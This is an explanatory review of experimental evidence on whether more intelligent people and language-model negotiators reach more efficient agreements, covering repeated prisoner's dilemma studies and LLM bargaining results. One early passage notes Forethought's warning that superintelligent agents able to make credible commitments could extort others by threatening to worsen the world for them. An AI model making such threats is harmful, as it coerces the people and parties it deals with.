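# Do more intelligent agents reach more efficient agreements? The evidence

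## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

Two parties who could both gain from an agreement often miss some of that gain. Unions and employers go through strikes that cost both of them money, and states fight wars that end on terms they could have agreed to at the start. Economists call an outcome inefficient if another available outcome would have left everyone involved better off. Many of these failures look like mistakes, in which somebody misread the other side, lost patience or missed a trade, so we might expect more intelligent parties to do better. Researchers have tested this with students, managers and traders, and more recently with language models, the AI systems that some companies now use to negotiate for them.

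### Two forms of the claim

The average form of the claim is that more intelligent agents reach more efficient agreements on average, with many exceptions. The limit form is that sufficiently intelligent agents reach fully efficient agreements.

The economist Garett Jones defends the average form of the claim for people. In *Economist Says Higher-IQ People are Nicer and More Cooperative*, an extract from his 2016 book *Hive Mind*, he expects high-scoring groups who spend enough time together to "find more win-win outcomes, growing a bigger pie". In an interview, Instituto Strom's *Hive Mind* (2018), he calls this "Coasian intelligence", after Ronald Coase, who argued that parties free to bargain can reach an outcome good for both, whichever of them starts with the advantage. In Quartz's *Having smart neighbors could mean a higher income for you*, Jones says the pattern holds in "many social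 settings, but not all".

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes the same claim for AI: "Better cognitive capabilities also means better coordination". He imagines every citizen having a software agent that could negotiate with a delivery truck's agent over diesel fumes on the street. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI is already collapsing the costs of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing them. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, also predicts a dramatic fall in these transaction costs.

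Part of that has little to do with intelligence. An agent that costs pennies to run and never tires would close deals that nobody now bothers to negotiate, even if it bargained no better than a person. Cheaper bargaining is therefore weak evidence that more intelligent bargainers waste less.

The usual argument for the limit form is that war destroys resources, so two agents clever enough to predict how a war would end could divide things accordingly without fighting. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on the long-run future, comes close to this view. It describes superintelligent delegates with abundant time to look for deals that benefit everyone, very small transaction costs and "iron-clad contracts". But Forethought warns that a party able to make credible commitments can extort the other side by threatening to make the world worse for them.

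In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton rejects the limit form of the claim. He lists ways in which perfectly rational agents can still reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than some alternative. They may have private information that they have reason not to reveal. They may be unable to bind themselves to a promise. Or each may commit to a demand before knowing what the other has committed to, and the demands turn out to be incompatible. None of these is a reasoning error, so it isn't obvious that better reasoning removes them.

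If agreements improved steadily with intelligence but levelled off at 95% of the available value, the average form would be true and the limit form false. The reverse could happen if agents become good at cheating before they become good at making binding promises. Clifton raises a similar possibility, that perfect powers of commitment and disclosure might end some kinds of conflict, while a small improvement in commitment makes agents more willing to carry out threats. Experiments provide direct evidence only about the average form, because nobody has tested an agent at the limit.

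### Why intelligence might help, and why it might not

Jones starts from a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs played a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. The winner, tit for tat, opens by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Jones draws a lesson from Axelrod, that players should be patient, pleasant and perceptive, and argues that people with higher IQs find all three easier. Patient players care about what a partner will do later, and perceptive players work out what game they are playing.

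Pleasantness is the surprising item. Jones's evidence includes a study in which about a thousand trainees at a truck-driving school played a trust game. The first player can send money, which is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return. The more intelligent trainees sent more, although they might have been expected to see that the second player has no reason to return anything.

Jones also argues that intelligent people better understand how others think. His example is a contest in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to half the group's average. If all the players were perfectly rational, and knew that the others were too, they would choose zero. Real groups don't, so zero usually loses. In a Swedish sample, the players with the highest intelligence test scores allowed for other people's mistakes and chose low numbers close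 to the best possible answer.

Negotiators also make plain errors. In *The Smart Negotiator*, Smithey Fulmer and Barry (2004) proposed that cognitive ability (what intelligence and reasoning tests measure in people) affects how negotiators gather information, make decisions and choose tactics. They offered propositions to test and remarked that few scholars had paid the question much attention. Krier adds that software agents avoid human fatigue, social awkwardness and irrational decisions.

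The best-known objection comes from the study of human evolution. In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) write, "Individual intelligence ought to serve the ends of both cooperation and defection". They suspect that it helps defection more, because trickery requires intelligence. They credit large-scale human cooperation mainly to culturally inherited institutions, such as the ceremonial gift exchanges that tie small foraging bands into a wider network of mutual aid.

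They cite no experiment to support their suspicion about trickery. They were also asking why humans cooperate on a scale that other apes don't, rather than whether a clever human cooperates more than a dull one. But the logical point still applies. A player who predicts others well in the number contest could use the same skill to spot a good trade or to cheat somebody.

Jones wrote on the blog Econlib in 2012 that cynicism is sometimes intelligent, but that someone who can sustain a truce can probably keep a good share of the prosperity that follows. Collins (2013), in *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, compares the evolutionary argument with Jones's work and leans towards Jones, citing his finding that students at schools with higher SAT scores cooperate more. Collins allows that patience alone may be enough in simple games.

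Both camps accept that intelligence helps agents get what they want. They disagree about whether agents benefit more from a larger total or a larger share of it. The answer depends heavily on whether the parties will meet again, whether contracts are binding, and how much each party can hide.

### Measuring what a deal wastes

The surplus from an agreement is how much more value the parties get in total with it than without it. Suppose Ana and Ben must settle two issues and get nothing if they fail to agree. Issue X is worth 100 to Ana and 40 to Ben. Issue Y is worth 40 to Ana and 100 to Ben.

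| Deal | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split each issue in half | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Ana takes X, Ben takes Y | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Ana takes both | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting everything down the middle looks fair, but it yields 60 less than the 200 Ana and Ben can create by trading across issues. Negotiation researchers call this kind of trading integrative bargaining. Distributive bargaining, by contrast, divides a fixed total, as when two people haggle over the price of a used car. The 200 is also the first-best surplus, the most Ana and Ben could create if neither had anything to hide and they agreed without delay.

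An agreement is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. The even split is not Pareto-efficient, because Ana and Ben would each gain 30 by trading instead. The deal in which Ana takes both issues is Pareto-efficient, because any change would leave her worse off, but its total is no higher than the even split's. For this reason, negotiation studies usually report joint gains, the sum of what the parties get.

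Ana and Ben can lose surplus by never agreeing (an impasse), which forfeits all 200, by settling for a poor deal such as the even split, or by taking too long to agree. Economists model delay with a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after each extra round of talks. If the factor is 0.9, a deal struck in round three is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of its round-one value, so the trade yields 162 instead of 200. That is still more than an even split in round one. The trade remains worth holding out for through round four, when it yields 146, but in round five it yields only 131, less than an immediate even split.

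A study that measures only one of these losses can mislead badly. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports 160 negotiations between AI agents, of which 96.2% ended in agreement after about six turns. The agents would have looked excellent on agreement rate alone, but only one of their agreements (0.7%) was Pareto-efficient, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value. On one issue both sides wanted the same thing, yet they failed to agree on it in 76.6% of deals. Overall, the agents did only 3.7 percentage points better than the average of all the packages that both sides would have accepted.

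Delay was the larger problem in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, in which a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller who didn't. The models agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of first-best surplus before discounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone), and with discounting, this delay lost them 21–34% of first-best surplus. It is debatable how much weight this loss deserves, because Liang and Xu chose the discount factors and treat them as a stress test. Software that gets through three rounds in seconds might lose almost nothing by waiting.

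Agents that reach equal totals may still differ in skill. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares the surplus achieved by people, language models and Bayesian programs (which update explicit probabilities as offers come in) with a computed maximum. Similar totals came from very different behavior. The Bayesian programs bargained aggressively and often refused offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models accepted most offers.

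### Agreements that nobody signs

Much of the evidence on people comes from a game with no negotiation in it. In the prisoner's dilemma each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. With typical payoffs:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 0, Ben 5 |
| **Ana defects** | Ana 5, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

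If Ben cooperates, Ana gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Ben's payoffs are the same, so two selfish players who reason correctly both defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium and the only one of the four outcomes that isn't Pareto-efficient. Clifton attributes this result to the lack of a binding contract. Anyone who defends the limit form therefore has to assume that very intelligent agents can bind themselves, or that they care about more than their own payoffs.

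Repeating the game can replace the contract. Let *p* be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows each round, and suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). A player who defects earns 5 once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting whenever *p* is 1/2 or more. At *p* = 3/4, for example, cooperating earns 12 and defecting earns 8.

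This is why cooperation in a repeated dilemma counts as an unspoken agreement. Each player gives up the tempting payoff of 5 in return for the other doing the same, and both earn 2 more per round than they would under mutual defection. The threat of retaliation enforces the agreement, as a court would enforce a contract. Jones compares it to a truce between two tribes that refrain from raiding each other at night. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because permanent defection remains an equilibrium no matter how likely the next round is, so the players still have to settle on cooperating.

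In the dilemma, the good terms are obvious and the hard part is keeping to them, whereas Ana and Ben, if a court will enforce whatever they sign, only have to find the right terms. A person or a model could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

### Measuring intelligence

In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning, the test-taker sees a grid of shapes with one piece missing and picks the piece that completes the pattern. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, tests reading and mathematics, and Jones uses it as a stand-in for IQ because the two correlate strongly. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The test measures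 the habit of checking one's first thought as well as the ability to do the sum.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. According to Collins, in *Jones's Hive Mind*, a single common factor, *g*, captures almost half of the variation across tests. Because more than half remains unexplained, studies that use different tests may not be measuring quite the same thing. Scores also correlate with patience and schooling, either of which could produce better agreements even if reasoning ability had no effect. Richerson and his colleagues doubt that individual intelligence makes much sense apart from the cultural tools, such as numbers and maps, that a person has learned to use.

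For language models, the counterpart of intelligence is capability, which researchers measure by benchmark scores, by chess-style ratings based on judges' choices between two models' answers, or by the developer's product tiers. Liang and Xu used tiers, sorting nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba into baseline, mid-tier and flagship. Tiers are a crude measure, and models from different companies also bargain differently. In self-play, where copies of the same model negotiate with each other, the buyer took on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's.

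### Smarter than whom?

The cleanest test of the average form compares how much surplus a smarter pair and a less smart pair create. Jones makes this comparison when he says that two high-scoring students cooperate more often than two lower-scoring ones. The equivalent for language models is self-play, but two copies of one model share all the same tendencies, which may help them coordinate for reasons unrelated to capability.

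Comparing a smarter party with its counterpart shows who gets more, not whether the agreement is more efficient. Suppose Ana outwits Ben and gets issue X and three-quarters of issue Y. She then has 130, which is 30 more than in the straightforward trade, but Ben has only 25, and the total falls from 200 to 155. In Project Deal, a trial by the AI company Anthropic that Liang and Xu describe, AI agents traded employees' belongings, and the more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. In Liang and Xu's own experiments, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini, against the same seller, cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. Neither result shows whether the stronger agent made the total larger.

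A third kind of study compares the same agent before and after a change, such as a negotiator who receives training or a model given more effort to reason, which Liang and Xu also tried. This removes differences of background or manufacturer. With people, though, the change is often practice, and someone who has played the same game forty times may play it better without having become more intelligent.

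## Do smarter people cooperate more when they meet repeatedly?

### When cooperation can last

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, players can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if the chance of another round is at least one-half. Other payoffs give other thresholds. Let *T* be the temptation, the payoff for defecting against someone who cooperates. Let *R* be the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and *P* the punishment each gets when both defect. Suppose Ben again answers any defection by defecting for good, a strategy called grim trigger. If Ana always cooperates, she expects *R*/(1 − *p*) in total. If she defects at once, she expects *T* + *pP*/(1 − *p*). Multiplying both by 1 − *p*, cooperating is at least as good when

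*R* ≥ (1 − *p*)*T* + *pP*, which rearranges to *p* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The top of the fraction is what Ana gains today by defecting. The bottom is that gain plus *R* − *P*, the amount she then loses in every later round. When *p* meets this condition, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium, because neither gains by deviating alone. No other threat would lower the threshold for steady cooperation, because Ana can always secure *P* by defecting, and grim trigger already leaves her with only *P*.

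Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested whether more intelligent groups get closer to this cooperative equilibrium. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper in 2019. Their main game had these payoffs:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | Ana 48, Ben 48 | Ana 12, Ben 50 |
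| **Ana defects** | Ana 50, Ben 12 | Ana 25, Ben 25 |

The threshold is (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08, so in principle an 8% chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation. Proto and colleagues ran the game with continuation probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5, both far above that. Steady cooperation and permanent defection are equilibria in both versions.

The two versions do differ in how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between grim trigger and always defecting, without knowing the other's choice. At *p* = 0.75 a game lasts four rounds on average. If Ben plays grim trigger, Ana expects 4 × 48 = 192 by doing the same and 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 by defecting, so cooperating gains her 67. If Ben always defects, grim trigger earns her 12 + 3 × 25 = 87 instead of 100, a loss of 13. Grim trigger therefore has the higher expected payoff if the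 chance that Ben plays it is above 13/(13 + 67), or about 16%. At *p* = 0.5 a game lasts two rounds on average. The gain shrinks to 21 while the loss stays at 13, so the chance must be above 13/34, or about 38%.

### Sorting players by score

The full set of experiments involved 792 people, mostly students at the University of Warwick. On the first day they had 30 seconds for each of 30 Raven's puzzles and filled in a personality questionnaire. On a later day Proto and colleagues sent those above the median score to one session and the rest to another, without telling them why. Of roughly 100 students they asked afterwards, only one or two guessed that intelligence was involved.

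In the main treatment, 66 students played in four high-scoring sessions and 64 in four low-scoring ones. The computer paired them anonymously, and after each round the game continued with probability 0.75. The ending was random because players who know which round is the last can defect in it without risking retaliation. When a game ended, everyone started another with a new partner, and this went on for 30 or 45 minutes.

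Proto and colleagues found no significant difference in cooperation between the high-scoring and low-scoring sessions for about the first 20 rounds. Cooperation rates then diverged, until participants cooperated 80–90% of the time in the high-scoring sessions and about 40% of the time in the low-scoring ones.

We can calculate the effect on the surplus from their estimates of the strategies students were using by the last five games, and what those strategies earn against each other. The high scorers' mix earns 46.3 units a round and the low scorers' mix 33.0. Mutual defection earns 25 and full cooperation 48, so the high scorers captured about 92% of the available gain and the low scorers about 35%.

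Some of this gap reflects practice. High scorers decided faster, so they had played more games by the end of the session. When Proto and colleagues compared the groups after similar numbers of games, high scorers earned an estimated 39.9 and low scorers 33.6, or about 65% and 37% of the available gain. That difference is still large, but it is roughly half the gap at the end of the session. Whether to discount the part due to practice depends on the question, because if quick thinkers learn more per hour, their extra practice is one way intelligence helps.

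Some of the low scorers could have earned more with the partners they had. At similar levels of experience, 43% of them always defected, which earned about 30 units a round, while a conditional strategy such as grim trigger or tit for tat earned 36.8. A defector could have gained nearly 7 units a round by switching, even if no one else did. The same conditional strategies earned 42.4 in the high-scoring group because more people reciprocated, so much of the benefit of being in a high-scoring session came from the other players.

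### Temptation now, loss later

One explanation is that intelligent people are simply more inclined to cooperate. To test this, Proto and colleagues had another 110 students, again sorted by score, play the same game with *p* = 0.5. Cooperation was low in both groups. It fell from about 50% to almost nothing in the low-scoring sessions, and it fell or stayed roughly flat in three of the four high-scoring sessions.

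In the fourth high-scoring session, cooperation rose over time instead. Proto and colleagues treat this session as an anomaly and report that, without it, the groups look similar. They may be right, but one session in four is a lot to exclude. The groups' estimated strategies also still differ at the end of this treatment, when 40% of high scorers and 23% of low scorers play conditionally cooperative strategies. I therefore think the result shows a much smaller gap but doesn't prove that there is none.

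The shares closely match what the payoffs would predict. At *p* = 0.5, conditional cooperation earns at least as much as always defecting only if at least 38% of partners reciprocate. Among the low scorers, fewer than 38% did, and always defecting earned more (27.9 units a round against 25.2). Among the high scorers, almost exactly 38% did, and the two kinds of strategy earned nearly the same. The high scorers responded sensibly to one another but still captured only about 22% of the available gain, although full cooperation was an equilibrium. This is evidence against the limit form of the claim, at least for players who can't talk or sign contracts.

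An earlier experiment complicates the idea that intelligence affects cooperation only through the fear of future losses. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, ran the trust game with trainee truckers that Jones cites. Each trainee stated what he or she would do in both roles. By Proto and colleagues' account, higher scorers sent more than lower scorers as first movers, and as second movers they returned more to a generous partner and less to a stingy one. They rewarded and punished their partners even though there was no later round in which doing so could influence the partner's behavior.

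Proto and colleagues then varied the game to see whether intelligence helps in any game with an efficient outcome, or only in games where players are tempted to abandon that outcome. All the games in this comparison had *p* = 0.75.

| Game | Efficient pattern | Gain this round from breaking it | High scorers against low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate, 48 each | 2 | Much more cooperation |
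| Battle of the sexes with compromise | Both compromise, 48 each | 4 | More compromise |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt stag, 48 each | None | No difference |
| Battle of the sexes | Agree on either outcome, one gets 48 and the other 25 | None | Same payoffs, more turn-taking |

In the stag hunt, a player who hunts stag gets 48 if the partner does too and nothing otherwise, while a player who hunts hare gets 25 either way. Once both hunt stag, a player who switches to hare immediately gets 23 less. High and low scorers both settled on stag early and stayed there. In the battle of the sexes, matching choices give one player 48 and the other 25, each player prefers a different match, and a mismatch gives both nothing. High and low scorers matched equally often. High scorers were over 10 percentage points more likely to take turns getting the 48, but this only evens out the shares, because every match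 gives the pair 73 in total.

The version with a compromise adds a temptation, because players who compromise get 48 each, but either could get 52 by deviating and leave the other with 12. The high scorers did better here, as in the prisoner's dilemma. This supports Proto and colleagues' view that intelligence matters when players must weigh a small gain now against a larger loss later. The stag hunt is weaker evidence, though, because both groups played it almost perfectly, which left little room for a difference.

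Proto and colleagues also sorted students by personality. Groups high in agreeableness, a trait that includes trust and altruism, opened with cooperation about 10 percentage points more often than groups low in it, but the difference mostly disappeared with experience. Less conscientious groups cooperated over 15 percentage points more often than more conscientious ones. Proto and colleagues attribute this to cautiousness, one component of conscientiousness, since a careful person may not want to risk cooperating and getting only 12. Of the traits they tested, only intelligence had a large positive effect that grew over the session.

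### Slips, or guesses about the last round?

To explain why low scorers would do worse even if they understood the game, Proto and colleagues borrow an idea from the psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues, who studied people reading aloud from pairs of letters and numbers. The readers sometimes had to switch sides at a signal. People with lower scores often ignored the signal, even though they could state the rule when asked. Psychologists call this goal neglect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equivalent would be a player who means to keep cooperating but takes the extra 2 units instead.

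To measure such slips, Proto and colleagues counted how often a player defected right after both had cooperated, which is not part of any strategy they identified. Players did this in about 2.5% of the relevant choices in the prisoner's dilemma and 7.4% in the compromise game, and people with higher scores did it much less often in both games. In the stag hunt and the ordinary battle of the sexes, they found no clear link between scores and the corresponding slips.

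Even slips this rare can greatly reduce cooperation. Suppose each player slips one time in twenty. The chance that both keep cooperating from one round to the next is then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and only about 74% of pairs keep cooperating through three such steps. With one slip in a hundred, 94% of pairs do. Each breakdown also affects later games, because players who have met defectors are less willing to cooperate in the first round. This could explain how two groups that began alike ended up so different.

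Response times are also consistent with this explanation. High scorers cooperated faster than they defected, as if cooperating had become routine, while low scorers took about the same time for both. High scorers were, if anything, more likely than low scorers to retaliate after a partner defected, which Proto and colleagues suggest makes them better teachers.

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2022), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, interpret those slips differently. Their players faced a computer that they knew would play grim trigger, and the screen displayed the computer's next move before they chose. Players therefore didn't have to guess what a partner was thinking, and had no partner to be kind to. The payoffs were 75 for mutual cooperation, 120 for defecting against a cooperator, 30 for mutual defection and 15 for cooperating against a defector, so the threshold is (120 − 75)/(120 − 30) =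 0.5. Each person played 24 games, four at each of six continuation probabilities (*p*) between 0.1 and 0.7. The best plan was to cooperate throughout the eight games with *p* above 0.5 and defect throughout the other sixteen.

Only two of 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, and one of 149 online workers played perfectly. People did respond to the odds. Among the students, first-round cooperation rose from 10% at *p* = 0.1 to 76% at *p* = 0.7. But more than half of the participants in each sample went back to cooperating at some point after defecting, which makes no sense against a machine that never cooperates again once a player has defected.

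Duffy and colleagues measured ability with seven questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 26 more points in total for the students and 62 more for the online workers; both groups averaged around 3,800. Higher scorers also made fewer of the senseless returns to cooperation. They did not cooperate more overall, but their choices depended more on whether cooperation was in their interest. Among online workers, raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.7 increased cooperation by 63 percentage points for people with above-median scores and by 33 for the rest.

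So when intelligence helped, it helped people earn more, by cooperating in some games and defecting in others. The low-continuation treatment at Warwick also suggests this. We shouldn't expect intelligent players to cooperate when they don't earn more by doing so.

The same experiment raises a problem for the goal-neglect explanation. Many players cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, apparently to get the temptation payoff just before the game ended. Duffy and colleagues call this sniping. It rests on a mistake, because the chance of another round is the same after round four as after round one, but more able players seem to make this mistake more often. Among students with above-median scores, cooperation was 28 percentage points lower by the fourth round than in the first, other things equal, compared with 10 points lower among the rest.

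Sniping looks exactly like the slips that Proto and colleagues counted, so some of those slips may have been deliberate. This doesn't undo their main result, because sniping by clever players can't explain why low scorers at Warwick defected more often after mutual cooperation. But we know less about why those low scorers defected than the word "error" implies. Against a human partner, a clever sniper would also destroy surplus just as surely as a forgetful player.

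### Mixed company

People outside laboratories rarely deal only with others of similar ability. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) therefore compared groups sorted by score with mixed groups, using 214 people in Heidelberg and the same payoffs with *p* = 0.75. About half played in high-scoring or low-scoring sessions, and the others played in sessions that combined the full range of scores.

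Over the first 20 games, players in the high-scoring sessions earned about 2.5 units a round more than players in mixed sessions and cooperated about 10 percentage points more. Players in the low-scoring sessions earned about 5.6 units less and cooperated about 22 percentage points less. Since the two sorted groups were the same size, sorting lowered the average player's earnings by roughly 1.5 units a round. After the twentieth game, the high-scoring sessions were no longer significantly ahead of the mixed ones, but the low-scoring sessions were still behind.

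The average form of the claim therefore needs refining, because mixed and sorted populations had about the same average ability, yet the mixed one produced a larger total payoff. Low scorers learned to cooperate faster when some of their partners were high scorers, and they gained more than the high scorers lost. In a similar treatment with 110 students in the earlier Warwick experiment, mixed sessions did about as well as high-scoring ones and clearly better than low-scoring ones. The payoffs of high and low scorers within the mixed sessions also converged over time, so the high scorers don't seem to have been profiting at the others' expense.

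After a partner defected on them, high scorers in mixed sessions were less likely to resume cooperation than high scorers in sorted sessions. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which each strategy has a set of states, such as "still cooperating" or "punishing", and an action for each state. A player can lose track of the state, which the researchers attribute mainly to working memory, or know the state and still choose the wrong action through inattention. In their data, people with higher scores made both kinds of error less often, and both declined with practice.

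In the model, the harshest strategy is always defecting, followed by grim trigger, tit for tat, and always cooperating. As errors become more frequent, harsher strategies tend to prevail. Conditional cooperation is valuable because it can produce long runs of mutual cooperation, which errors cut short. Always defecting does not depend on such runs, and it remains the best reply to itself at any error rate. If players moved to the wrong state as often as to the right one, always defecting would be the only strategy in equilibrium with these payoffs.

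This predicts that groups who make more errors will defect more, even if every member wants to earn as much as possible. The Heidelberg data fit this prediction. In the low-scoring sessions, the estimated share of players who always defected started just above 40% and settled just above 20%, while in the other sessions it fell close to zero. But in the low-scoring sessions at Warwick, with the same payoffs and continuation probability, the share was still 44% in the last five games. The effect had the same direction in both countries, but its size evidently depends on who takes part.

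In both experiments the players knew nothing about their partners' scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) ran the same prisoner's dilemma with 100 people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt, all in mixed sessions. In half of the design, the screen showed players their own Raven's score and an approximate range for their partner's.

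Disclosure lowered cooperation. In the first half of the session, the share of games that players opened with cooperation was about 15 percentage points lower than in sessions without disclosure. The drop came mainly from the higher-scoring partners, who became about 12.5 points less likely to open with cooperation. The wider the difference in scores, the less likely they were to do so. Evidence on the lower-scoring partners is mixed. They opened with cooperation slightly less often, but by some estimates fewer of them followed a strategy of always defecting. In first rounds, lower-scoring partners earned about 2.3 units less than without disclosure, while the earnings of higher-scoring partners did not change significantly.

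Lambrecht and colleagues think that high scorers stop trusting partners whom they expect to play badly. If so, the expectation did more harm than the partners' actual play, since mixed groups cooperate well when scores aren't disclosed. But a ranking on the screen might also make people competitive, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. A treatment that disclosed scores on an irrelevant task would have helped. Proto and colleagues had earlier told players their own scores and the session average in two sorted sessions, and cooperation there was similar to that in other sessions. Two sessions are weak evidence, but they suggest that disclosure harms cooperation when people learn that their scores differ.

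A further 330 people played the battle of the sexes under the same two conditions. When a match paid each player 48 for their preferred outcome and 25 for the other, disclosure made the higher-scoring partner more likely to insist on their preferred outcome. Pairs then matched about 6 points less often in the first half of the session, earning nothing when they mismatched, and the higher scorers did not get their preferred outcome more often. When the worse payoff was 12 instead of 25, disclosure had no significant effect on how often pairs matched, and the lower scorers got their preferred outcome more often. Apparently the lower scorers had too much to lose by giving way, and the higher scorers seem to have anticipated this.

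### What sorting by score leaves open

Researchers can't assign intelligence at random, so high-scoring sessions also differ from low-scoring ones in whatever else goes with a high score. Proto and colleagues checked the obvious differences. In the main Warwick treatment, the groups had similar personality scores and cultural backgrounds, and the cooperation gap remained after statistical adjustments. Differences they didn't measure, such as the quality of students' schooling, could still contribute to the gap. School grades also had a slight effect on the sorting, because one of the rules for breaking ties at the cutoff put students with better grades in the high-scoring session.

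Patience is another possible explanation. Duffy and colleagues found that among students with lower test scores, those who described themselves as patient cooperated more, even against the robot. Patience shouldn't matter much in a game that is over in minutes and pays everyone at the end, but they suggest that people who find a problem hard fall back on habits from ordinary life. If so, patience can affect cooperation even when it has no bearing on the best strategy, and a comparison of high and low scorers could partly reflect that effect.

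The number of independent observations is also smaller than it seems. Players in a session keep meeting one another, so an early run of defections can reduce cooperation throughout the session. Similarly, in Proto and colleagues' own model, the same population can settle into cooperation or defection depending on where it starts. For some purposes, then, the Warwick comparison is between two groups of four sessions. The evidence is stronger because the pattern appeared across individual sessions and again in Heidelberg, but the exceptional session at *p* = 0.5 shows how much one session can vary.

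Finally, the efficient outcome was easy to find in these games. Proto and colleagues chose them so that "a typical college student can easily identify the equilibrium". High scorers were better at keeping to an arrangement that everyone could see, so the results are weak evidence about who would find a good trade across a dozen issues.

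## Do groups and nations with higher test scores cooperate more?

### Comparing schools

The Warwick and Heidelberg experiments sorted people by score within a laboratory. Garett Jones had earlier looked for the same pattern across laboratories. He recalls on Econlib that he had no lab in 2005, so he collected every prisoner's dilemma study he could find. *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008) draws on 36 experiments run at American universities from 1959 to 2003. Jones compared cooperation rates with each school's average SAT score. He also recorded other features, such as whether the school was private and whether the students played for cash.

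Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their school's average test score. The original experimenters weren't comparing schools, so they had no reason to favor this result, and a pattern found across so many laboratories is unlikely to come from the habits of one of them.

The comparison has other weaknesses. An SAT average describes a whole school, and the students who volunteer for an experiment may not be typical of it. Selective schools also attract richer students, and whether a school is private captures only part of that difference in wealth. Students at a small residential college might expect to meet again, which would give them a reason to cooperate unrelated to test scores.

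Differences in experimental design alone could also produce Jones's result, if experimenters at selective schools happened to choose longer games or payoffs more favorable to cooperation. At Warwick, cooperation fell sharply when the chance of another round dropped from 0.75 to 0.5. With only 36 experiments, it is hard to adjust for all of these factors at once. Jones reworked the data in a 2013 paper subtitled "Results for corrected and extended datasets", and he and his co-authors continued to report that cooperation is higher at schools with higher scores.

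### Comparing pairs

*Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2014) avoided most of these problems by testing the players themselves. At George Mason University, 167 students each played ten rounds with one anonymous partner. Mutual cooperation paid each player $1 a round, and mutual defection paid 25 cents. If only one player defected, the defector got $1.50 and the cooperator got nothing. Afterwards the students had 45 minutes for 60 Raven's puzzles, and they also took tests of patience, risk tolerance and personality.

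The students cooperated 52% of the time in the first round and 23% in the tenth, and both partners cooperated in 22% of rounds overall. Everyone knew that round ten was the last, so two selfish players who reasoned backwards from the end should have defected throughout. They would defect in round ten because no later round could reward cooperation, which would leave them no reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the first round.

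For two partners who each scored one standard deviation above average, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues estimate that the 22% would rise to about 32%, though the increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 19 percentage points. Such a pair would also earn about 11% more than the average of $11.90, but this estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A pair earns $5 if both partners always defect and $20 if both always cooperate, so the average pair captured 46% of the available gain and the higher-scoring pair would capture about 55%.

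A player's own score, however, did not clearly predict that player's cooperation or earnings. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest that the link between intelligence and cooperation may be "emergent", appearing only when two high scorers meet. The data are too noisy to give this much support. The estimate for individuals was also positive, at 2.6 points more cooperation per standard deviation, and the margin of error allows for an effect of about 7 points.

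The earnings estimates suggest that roughly half the benefit of a player's high score goes to the other player. A player who scores one standard deviation higher earns about 30 cents more over the ten rounds. If both players score that much higher, each earns 50 to 65 cents more. These estimates are imprecise, but they are a rare attempt to measure, within one game, how much one person's intelligence benefits another.

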